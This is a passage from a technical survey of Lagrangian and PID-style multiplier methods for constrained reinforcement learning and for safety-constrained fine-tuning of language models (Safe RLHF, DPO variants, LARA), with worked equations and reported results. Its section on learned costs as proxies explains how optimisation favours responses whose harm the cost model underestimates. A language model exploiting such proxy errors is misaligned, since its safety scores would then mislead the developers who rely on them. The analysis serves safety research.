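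The effect of the proportional term is easy to compute in the example with a budget of 2 where the agent can only go fast or medium. Let $y$ be the probability of going fast minus its optimal value of $1/3$. With very small steps and no derivative term, near the saddle point,

$$\ddot y=-2K_P\,\dot y-2K_I\,y .$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction, where the $K_P$ term is the friction. With $K_I=1$ and $K_P=0.1$, each swing is about a third smaller than the one before. Regularisation with $\tau=0.1$ damped the same example about equally fast but left the final policy over the budget. A PID controller doesn't have this bias, because a positive integral stops changing only when the cost equals the budget.

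However, the right gains depend on how quickly the policy responds to the price. Suppose instead that the price changes the acceleration of the cost, so that $\ddot e=-\lambda$. The excess cost then follows

$$\dddot e+K_D\,\ddot e+K_P\,\dot e+K_I\,e=0,$$

and its swings die out only if all three gains are positive and $K_PK_D>K_I$. Without a derivative term they grow. Gains that work on one task can therefore fail on another.

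Stooke and colleagues reported that PID control achieved the best results on Safety Gym at the time and was less sensitive to settings than ordinary multiplier updates. Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, PID control did not perform significantly differently from ordinary updates, even after considerable tuning.

### How sensitive the results are to the multiplier

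In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and automatically updated multipliers on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for each of two budgets with gradient updates and with PI control, which is PID without the derivative term. They used ten random seeds per setting, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. They first presented the work at a EurIPS 2025 workshop as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

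The multiplier that met a given budget differed widely between tasks, and the results varied a lot between seeds. The table gives averages over the last 5% of training for four of the sixteen combinations of task and budget.

| Task | Budget | Fixed: reward / cost | Gradient: reward / cost | PI: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Point Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
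| Point Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

Gradient updates met the budget on average in twelve of the sixteen combinations and never exceeded it by more than 3. PI control and the fixed multiplier each met it in nine. Among the methods that met the budget, gradient updates earned the most reward in seven combinations, PI control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, Point Goal with a budget of 25, every method exceeded the budget.

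PI control might have done better with other gains. Spoor and colleagues tested only one pair, both 0.0001. On Point Goal with a budget of 10, PI control exceeded the budget by about 17. With an excess that size, the integral term takes about 590 epochs, a third of the run, to raise the multiplier by 1.

A fixed multiplier can also give very different policies from one seed to the next. On HalfCheetah, the cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so at least one of the ten runs must have exceeded the budget of 400. One would expect this spread near a multiplier where a low-cost policy and a high-cost one earn almost the same penalised reward. With PI control, which can correct a run that exceeds the budget, the standard deviation was only 62.

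On the Hopper task, reward rose steeply with cost up to about 25, slowly from there to 300, and steeply again above 300. The best constrained reward is concave in the budget, so the true curve cannot become steeper again. Choosing at random between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one would earn more reward than the policies in the middle at the same average cost, which suggests that training did not find the best policies there. Averaging and smoothing over noisy seeds may also have distorted the curve.

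The experiments rescale the cost gradient by a factor $\beta$ so that it has the same length as the reward gradient. The effective multiplier on the cost is therefore $\lambda\beta$, and $\lambda$ alone is not a shadow price. Because $\beta$ changes during training, the effective multiplier changes even when $\lambda$ is fixed, and values of $\lambda$ from these experiments cannot be reused in code without the same scaling.

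Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several budgets, since the ranking at one budget may not hold at another. They also ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than the one they need, because a method that meets the budget on average can still produce individual runs that exceed it.

### Disturbance-rejection control

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace PID control with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They assume that the acceleration of the cost equals an unknown disturbance minus the multiplier. An observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the controller adds this estimate to the multiplier to cancel the disturbance.

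The controller also starts with a looser budget. Its target $r$ begins at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to $b$, so the price does not jump at the start of training. If $e$ is now the cost minus this moving target, the multiplier works out as

$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\!\int\! e\,dt-\ddot r ,$$

where $k_p$ and $k_d$ are positive constants and $\omega$ sets the speed of the observer. The first three terms are a PID controller. Multiplying out its gains shows that they always satisfy $K_PK_D>K_I$, the stability condition above. What the method adds to PID is therefore the moving target and a rule that adjusts $\omega$ during training, based on how abruptly the cost changes. The proof of stability applies to the simplified model of the cost, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and not to the neural network policy.

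They tested the method on twelve combinations of robot and task, with five seeds and a cost budget of 25. The next table gives results for PPO over all of training. A violation is an episode whose total cost exceeds the budget.

| Task | Violations: gradient / PID / ADRC | Average cost: gradient / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| Car Button | 90% / 85% / 50% | 84 / 69 / 34 |
| Car Circle | 47% / 53% / 21% | 34 / 31 / 19 |
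| Car Push | 68% / 62% / 42% | 43 / 34 / 29 |
| Racecar Goal | 81% / 72% / 47% | 54 / 49 / 30 |
| Racecar Push | 58% / 71% / 47% | 36 / 50 / 29 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on all five tasks, but its average cost was still above the budget on four of them. Its advantage was less consistent with other learning algorithms. On Racecar Button, for example, ordinary gradient updates had fewer violations than ADRC with both DDPG (76% against 85%) and TD3 (72% against 84%), two algorithms that reuse old data.

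Cautious methods also score better on violation rate. A CMDP limits the average cost, and a policy that uses the whole budget will often exceed it in individual episodes. ADRC reduced violations partly by leaving budget unused. On the Hopper task with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, replacing PID with ADRC lowered the violation rate from 39% to 1%, but it also lowered the average cost to 12 and the reward by a quarter. On Swimmer with TRPO, ADRC improved both the violation rate and the reward.

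Zhang and colleagues argue that PID needs careful tuning and that their method, ADRC, needs much less. But ADRC also depends on its settings. On Racecar Goal with PPO, raising $k_p$ from 0.01 to 1 increased its violation rate from 20% to 70%, still below PID's 79%. They tested PID with only one set of gains in this comparison, $K_P=0.1$ and $K_I=K_D=0.01$. These gains fail the condition $K_PK_D>K_I$, so the simplified model predicts growing oscillations. Better PID gains might have narrowed the difference.

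### Computing the multiplier afresh

Two other methods from 2026 do not adjust the multiplier gradually. Each computes a new one from the latest data.

If the policy is held fixed, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero when the policy is under the budget and as large as allowed when it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this jump with a smooth response. In each round the multiplier solves

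$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(c+m(\lambda)-b\big),$$

limited to values between zero and a cap. Here $c$ is the average cost of the latest episodes, $m(\lambda)$ is a weighted average that favours episodes with a high penalised return, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the response. A search over one variable finds the solution in 15 steps, so the multiplier needs no learning rate.

The strength $\beta$ still needs tuning. In the example with a budget of 2, an agent that randomises at every step has nearly the same cost in every run, so $m(\lambda)$ is about $c$ and the multiplier is $\beta(2c-2)$. The penalty therefore begins at half the budget, which can prevent overshoot. At the constrained optimum, where $c=2$, the multiplier must be $4/3$, which requires $\beta=2/3$. The method would settle at a cost of 3 with $\beta=1/3$ and at a cost of 1.5 with $\beta=4/3$. Yu and colleagues likewise prove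 exact optimality only for a $\beta$ calculated from the optimal multiplier, which is unknown in advance, and bound the violation for other values.

HASARD is a set of tasks that the agent sees through a first-person camera. In 6 of the 18 HASARD settings tested, the method achieved a higher average reward than the human baseline while keeping the average cost within the budget.

The boundary-seeking policy gradient of Fan and colleagues has no separate multiplier update. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the policy's parameters. The method removes the part of $g_r$ that would change the cost, then adds a step along $g_c$ that moves the cost towards the budget from either side. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the result is $g_r-\hat\lambda g_c$ with

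$$\hat\lambda=\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}+\eta\,\frac{\hat J_c-b}{\|g_c\|}.$$

The first term, a local version of the shadow price, is the reward gained per unit of cost when the policy moves along $g_c$. The second term, with strength $\eta$, corrects any deviation from the budget.

With exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the cost converges to the budget. If the policy also converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum on the boundary, but it may be only a local optimum. The method assumes that the optimal policy's cost equals the budget. If the optimal cost is lower, the second term pushes the agent's cost above it. On one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, the method earned more reward and stayed closer to the budget than the methods Fan and colleagues compared it with.

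### A multiplier for every state

A limit on the average cost lets an agent take a serious risk in one place if it is careful elsewhere. Some applications need a constraint, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, to hold in every state. Each state then has its own multiplier, and when states are continuous, a second neural network has to represent the multipliers as a function $\lambda(s)$.

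A network that outputs a multiplier for each state oscillates more under ordinary gradient updates than a single multiplier does. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. An update that raises the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in similar states nearby, including safe ones. Once the policy avoids the hazard, the training data no longer include it, so later updates can erase a penalty that the agent still needs.

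Their remedy begins with the augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty responds to a violation at once. They also change how the network learns. Let $F(s)$ be a function that is positive if the policy will break the constraint at some point after state $s$, and zero or negative otherwise. Each round computes a target for every sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big(0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big),$$

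where $\rho$ is the weight of the quadratic penalty, and then fits the network to these targets by regression. A direct gradient step would change the price in each state by an amount that depends on the network's parameters as well as on the violation.

The choice of $F$ affects whether the multipliers can decrease. If $F$ is the expected discounted number of future violations, it is never negative. The targets then never fall below the current multipliers, so a multiplier that is too large stays too large unless fitting errors happen to lower it. No policy can satisfy such a constraint strictly, so the Slater condition also fails and the optimal multipliers may have no upper limit. A function that becomes negative in safe states, such as one based on the distance to the nearest danger, lets the multipliers decrease again.

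### Safety during training and of the final policy

Any violation during training can damage a physical robot, whereas in a simulator only the final policy matters. Most of the ADRC results count violations during training. On Racecar Goal with PPO, ADRC exceeded the budget in 20% of training episodes even with the best settings tested, which would be unacceptable on real hardware. In a separate test of final policies on Swimmer with PPO, 14% of episodes exceeded the budget with ADRC and 28% with PID, although both policies had an average cost below 25.

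The averages that Spoor and colleagues report fall between these two measures. They cover the last 5% of a run, about 88 epochs, so one policy's unused budget can offset another's violations, and the final network may do worse than the average.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep the agent close to the budget throughout training. Each update maximises a local estimate of the reward while keeping a similar estimate of the cost within the budget. CPO doesn't need to carry a multiplier from one update to the next, but each update takes more computation and relies on estimates that can be wrong.

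In published comparisons, CPO has not been safer than Lagrangian methods. *Saute RL* measured episode costs during training on the Car Goal task:

| Method | Mean cost | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 73 |
| TRPO with gradient updates of the multiplier | 16.7 | 64 |
| PID control | 13.7 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 |

CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian method had almost the same mean cost, and neither was much safer than an agent without constraints. Sauté, the paper's own method, adds the remaining budget to the state so that the agent can base its actions on it.

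*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, followed by those based on CPO. The CPO methods kept more of the reward that an unconstrained agent earns, but they were less safe on complex robots. On robot arms, the Lagrangian methods earned little or no reward. Both comparisons predate the controllers of 2026.

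## Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A model trained only for helpfulness may also help with harmful requests, so some researchers add a limit on harm. The result is a single-step CMDP in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

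### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (2023) set out the version that later work builds on. One network gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ for helpfulness, and another gives it a cost $c(x,y)$ for harm. The fine-tuned model $\pi$ should solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[c(x,y)]\le b .$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over prompts $x$ and responses $y$ sampled from $\pi$. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, discourages drift towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly.

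*Safe RLHF* uses PPO-Lagrangian and repeats the whole process for three rounds. From the second round on, red-teamers also tried to provoke harmful responses to collect more prompts.

The cost model learns from two kinds of label. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes, annotators say which of two responses is more harmful and also whether each is safe. If $c_1$ is the score of the more harmful response and $c_2$ that of the other, the loss for one pair is

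$$-\log\sigma(c_1-c_2)-\log\sigma(s_1c_1)-\log\sigma(s_2c_2),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Comparisons alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, because adding a constant to both scores does not change their difference. The safety labels fix it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) accordingly calls a response safe exactly when its cost is at most zero.

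Implementations often update the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images as input, $\log\lambda$ rises by $\alpha\lambda$ times the overspending, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and the overspending is calculated from a moving average of recent costs. With $\alpha=0.1$ and an overspending of 1, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 10% per update, but a multiplier of 0.01 grows by only 0.1%. Because the multiplier shrinks while costs stay within the budget, the penalty can take many updates to return after a long period of compliance.

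An early experiment appears in *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a widely used dataset of prompts and responses with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. PPO-Lagrangian training lowered the costs of responses to red-team prompts from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. A fixed cost model measured the change, so the result shows that training lowered that model's scores, but it doesn't show how people would judge the responses.

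### The best response in closed form

In control tasks, finding the best response to a multiplier means training a policy. Here the KL penalty gives a formula for it. Fix a prompt and a multiplier, and define

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses of any model $\pi$ gives, for each prompt,

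$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive. The unique best response is therefore $\pi_\lambda$, and the dual function is

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)+\lambda b .$$

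As with entropy smoothing, the function has no kinks, and its slope is the budget minus the expected cost of $\pi_\lambda$. That cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises.

Suppose that for one prompt the reference model gives a detailed answer 20% of the time, with reward 2 and cost 1, and otherwise refuses, with reward 0 and cost −1. Let $\beta=1$ and $b=0$. The best response gives the detailed answer with odds of $\tfrac14\exp(2-2\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0$, it gives the detailed answer 65% of the time, at an average cost of 0.30. Meeting the budget exactly requires even odds, so $\lambda=1-\log 2$, or about 0.31. With $\beta=0.5$ the multiplier would be 0.65, because a weaker KL penalty lets the model move further towards the detailed answer.

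### Estimating the multiplier from samples

The formula for $D$ averages only over the reference model's responses, which do not depend on $\lambda$. A developer can therefore sample and score responses once, then compute the slope of $D$ for any $\lambda$ by reweighting the scores. Each response gets a weight proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$, and the weighted average of the costs estimates the cost of $\pi_\lambda$. Since this estimate falls as $\lambda$ rises, a binary search finds the optimal multiplier.

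*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the usual alternation between policy and multiplier updates by first minimising this dual, $D$, and then fine-tuning the model once with the resulting penalised reward. In an ordinary CMDP, training once at the best multiplier can fail because several policies can be optimal at that multiplier, but the KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique.

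Estimates from small samples can still be inaccurate. In the example above, 20 samples should contain four detailed answers, but if they contain five, the estimated multiplier is 0.45 instead of 0.31. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but not the bias from having few responses per prompt.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for the multiplier that covers both effects. The bound's constants grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. If $\beta=1$, rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and the search covers multipliers up to 1, reducing the bound on the slope's bias to 0.1 takes about 240 million responses per prompt. The theorem shows that the estimate converges, but it gives little information about accuracy with the 20 responses per prompt used in the paper.

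### Training methods

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) places these methods in a common framework. The methods differ mainly in how accurately they solve for the policy before each multiplier update. *Safe RLHF* takes a few gradient steps, while the one-shot method uses the exact formula.

The exact formula describes an ideal distribution that a network may be unable to represent or training may fail to find. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best multiplier for the ideal distribution may not be the best one for the network. Restricting policies to those a network can represent can also leave a duality gap and bring back the kinks in the dual function.

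Their method is dual descent initialized with one-shot training. They bound the resulting shortfalls in reward and constraint satisfaction by a term for how well the network can represent the ideal policy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, they report better constraint satisfaction and a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The method requires a full round of fine-tuning for each multiplier.

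Zhang and colleagues also state the constraint relative to the reference model. With costs in place of their utilities, the fine-tuned model's expected cost must be lower than the reference model's by at least a given amount. A cost model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so its scores for each prompt may be off by an unknown constant, but subtracting the reference model's cost cancels that constant.

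Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training separate reward and cost models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves the best-response formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best response to $r$ without a constraint. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO can then fit the language model to the comparisons directly.

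With a constraint, this would need comparisons by penalised reward, whereas annotators compare helpfulness and harm separately. Du and colleagues first train $\pi_r$ by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness data. The constrained best response is the same model with harmful responses made less likely,

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Solving for the cost difference between a more harmful response $y_1$ and a less harmful $y_2$ gives

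$$c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

The method fits $\pi_\lambda$ to the harm comparisons through this formula and repeats the fit as the multiplier changes. It saves memory by training two models instead of the three that *Safe RLHF* trains. A developer who already has a helpful model can skip the first step.

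Du and colleagues bound both the loss of reward and the constraint violation. An online version of their method collects new comparisons, with bonuses for exploring unfamiliar responses, so its guarantee no longer depends on how well the original data cover the possible responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, they report better results than SafeDPO, which reorders preference pairs by safety and trains a single model. Their method also outperformed SACPO, which trains for the two goals in separate steps and needs the optimal multiplier in advance, but it only matched the variant P-SACPO.

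Li and colleagues keep the alternating updates, which need little compute, and add optimistic steps. For ideal distributions, they prove that the final policy and multiplier converge linearly to the saddle point. For networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the saddle point, whose size depends on sampling and approximation errors.

They illustrate the problem with two responses, where the budget allows the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The reference model uses it exactly that often, so the reference is optimal, with a multiplier of 1. With $\beta=0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6, plain primal-dual updates kept oscillating, while optimistic ones converged. But if the policy and multiplier move simultaneously, the KL penalty damps small oscillations whenever the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24.

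Li and colleagues also used large steps in the language-model experiment to make the plain method unstable. They fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with the public reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version scored higher on reward and lower on cost than the plain one. The policy used ordinary PPO, so only the multiplier update was optimistic. The result is evidence that optimism protects against a poor step size, but a well-tuned plain method might do as well.

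### Choosing among sampled responses

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model's weights unchanged. Their method, LARA, estimates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the reference model's responses to 2,000 prompts. For each user prompt, the model generates 20 responses and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. To be cautious, they resample this calibration data 10,000 times and use the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers, which takes about two minutes.

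They tested different budgets on Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion parameters:

| Budget | Multiplier | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

The shadow price rises steeply as the budget approaches the lowest cost that selection can achieve, since the chosen response can't be safer than the safest of the 20. At the intermediate budgets, the cost is about 0.13 lower than necessary. The cautious percentile may be part of the reason. Picking the top-scoring response also only approximates $\pi_\lambda$, which draws responses at random and depends on $\beta$.

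Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, with responses scored by public reward and cost models. At a budget of −4, LARA's responses were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. With a multiplier of 0 the responses were very harmful, and with a multiplier of 2 they lost helpfulness for little gain in safety. *Safe RLHF* had the best trade-off overall. LARA avoids fine-tuning, but it must generate 20 responses for every one it returns.

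They also used the penalised reward to steer the choice of each word during generation. The same judges rated all these variants less helpful than the starting model. The strongest variant used a network that predicts the final score from an unfinished response, whereas a reward model trained only on complete responses is unreliable on unfinished ones.

### Averages that hide severe failures

A model meets a budget of −4 if 90% of its responses have a cost of −5 and the other 10% have a cost of 5. If a cost above zero means a response is unsafe, one response in ten is clearly unsafe. These responses may all be to the same few prompts, such as requests for help with one kind of crime, because the budget limits the average cost over all prompts and responses.

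Limiting how often responses are unsafe, as Roy and colleagues suggest, prevents very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, and the dual formula still applies. If the limit is 1%, however, the unsafe responses can still all come from a few prompts. Requiring $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every response is less practical. Du and colleagues describe this as hard to achieve with neural networks and relax it to an average, and a model that assigns some probability to every possible response cannot satisfy it at all.

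*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to individual examples in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from given responses. The loss on almost every safety example must stay below a tolerance, so good results on easy examples cannot make up for failures on hard ones. The paper uses the same approach to teach models when to call external tools. A constraint on the given responses does not directly limit what else the model may write.

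Estimation error is a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes *Safe RLHF* for giving no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes a guarantee that holds with high probability. This protects against an unlucky sample, but a model whose average cost is within the limit with 95% confidence can still fail severely in some cases. Chittepu and colleagues mention another method that addresses rare, severe harms by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

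### Learned costs as proxies

A learned harm score has no natural units, unlike a count of collisions. Chittepu and colleagues used a budget of −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the two models started from very different average costs. Meeting either budget shows only that the language model's outputs score low enough on the learned cost model.

Training also favors responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Under the best-response formula, an underestimate of $\delta$ multiplies a response's odds, relative to a correctly scored alternative, by $\exp(\lambda\delta/\beta)$. With $\lambda=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=2$, the factor is about 55. A stronger KL penalty (larger $\beta$) reduces the effect, and a larger multiplier $\lambda$ increases it.

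Chittepu and colleagues may have encountered this problem. When GPT-4o-mini rather than the public cost model judged the responses, changing LARA's multiplier made almost no difference to the ratings of helpfulness or harm. They argue that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public models. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if LARA had improved the cost model's score without making responses less harmful. Human ratings could distinguish the two explanations.

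Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give more direct evidence of errors. They asked *Safe RLHF*'s model 1,000 questions, and its cost model rated only 94 of the answers safe. Their own cost model rated 786 safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The *Safe RLHF* cost model appeared to react to alarming words; for example, it flagged an answer that advised a novelist to have a character call a locksmith.

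Pandit and colleagues attribute the keyword errors to the training comparisons, which force the cost model to rank safe responses against each other. With $k$ responses there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so they argue that comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero. This argument counts each label once, but in the loss given earlier, every comparison includes the labels of both responses. Suppose the highest-scoring safe response has a positive score and annotators rank every unsafe response as more harmful. Each comparison with a safer response pushes the score up with a gradient of at most one half, while the accompanying label pushes it down with a gradient of more than one half. The score therefore falls, so the keyword errors probably have another cause, such as the training data.

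Their cost model learns from 2,500 responses with absolute labels and no comparisons. It treats any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, it scored 0.91 on *Safe RLHF*'s responses, compared with 0.89 for human judges and 0.07 for the older cost model.

Another way to handle errors is to train a policy against the worst objective in a set of plausible ones, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. Their experiments include a language-model safety task. Independent errors of up to $\delta$ affect every policy equally, as independent changes to a reward do, so robust training against them is the same as lowering the budget by $\delta$. Robust training changes more than the budget only if the set describes which errors are likely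 to occur together.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit and colleagues also replace the learned multiplier with a fixed weight $w$ on overspending alone:

$$\max_\pi\;J_r(\pi)-w\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

Unlike the Lagrangian, this penalty does not reward a policy for staying under budget. A policy that exceeds the budget by $v$ has a return of at most $J^*(b)+\lambda^*v$, so its value after the penalty is at most $J^*(b)-(w-\lambda^*)v$. If the weight $w$ is larger than $\lambda^*$, no policy that exceeds the budget can match the constrained optimum. In the example with three speeds and a budget of 2, setting $w=2$ makes the mixture of one third fast and two thirds medium the only optimal policy, which no fixed Lagrangian penalty can do.

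The weight still has to exceed the unknown $\lambda^*$. Pandit and colleagues prove that $w\ge R/\varepsilon$ keeps the violation below $\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative, the proof requires twice that weight. In practice, they chose a moderate weight by trying several values.

The fixed weight does not remove the instability either. The gradient includes the full penalty when the measured cost is above the budget and none when it is below. This is equivalent to a multiplier that jumps between $w$ and 0, so noisy cost estimates can switch the penalty on and off. The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum and the average cost, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation.

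Human judges compared their model with three others on 1,172 prompts, some of which were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training:

| Opponent | Helpfulness: wins / losses / ties | Harmlessness: wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 602 / 503 / 67 | 677 / 455 / 40 |
| SACPO | 695 / 461 / 16 | 554 / 509 / 109 |
| P-SACPO | 432 / 258 / 482 | 127 / 97 / 948 |

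The new model is clearly more harmless than *Safe RLHF*, but its advantage over SACPO is small enough to be chance. On a separate set of 120 jailbreak prompts, 106 of the new model's responses were safe, against 22 for *Safe RLHF*. The paper's own cost model, which had also guided the training, classified the responses.

The new model differs from *Safe RLHF* in both its cost model and its penalty, so these comparisons cannot show which change helped. Given the errors in the older cost model, better labels could account for most of the improvement. Training with a learned multiplier and the new cost model would separate the two effects.
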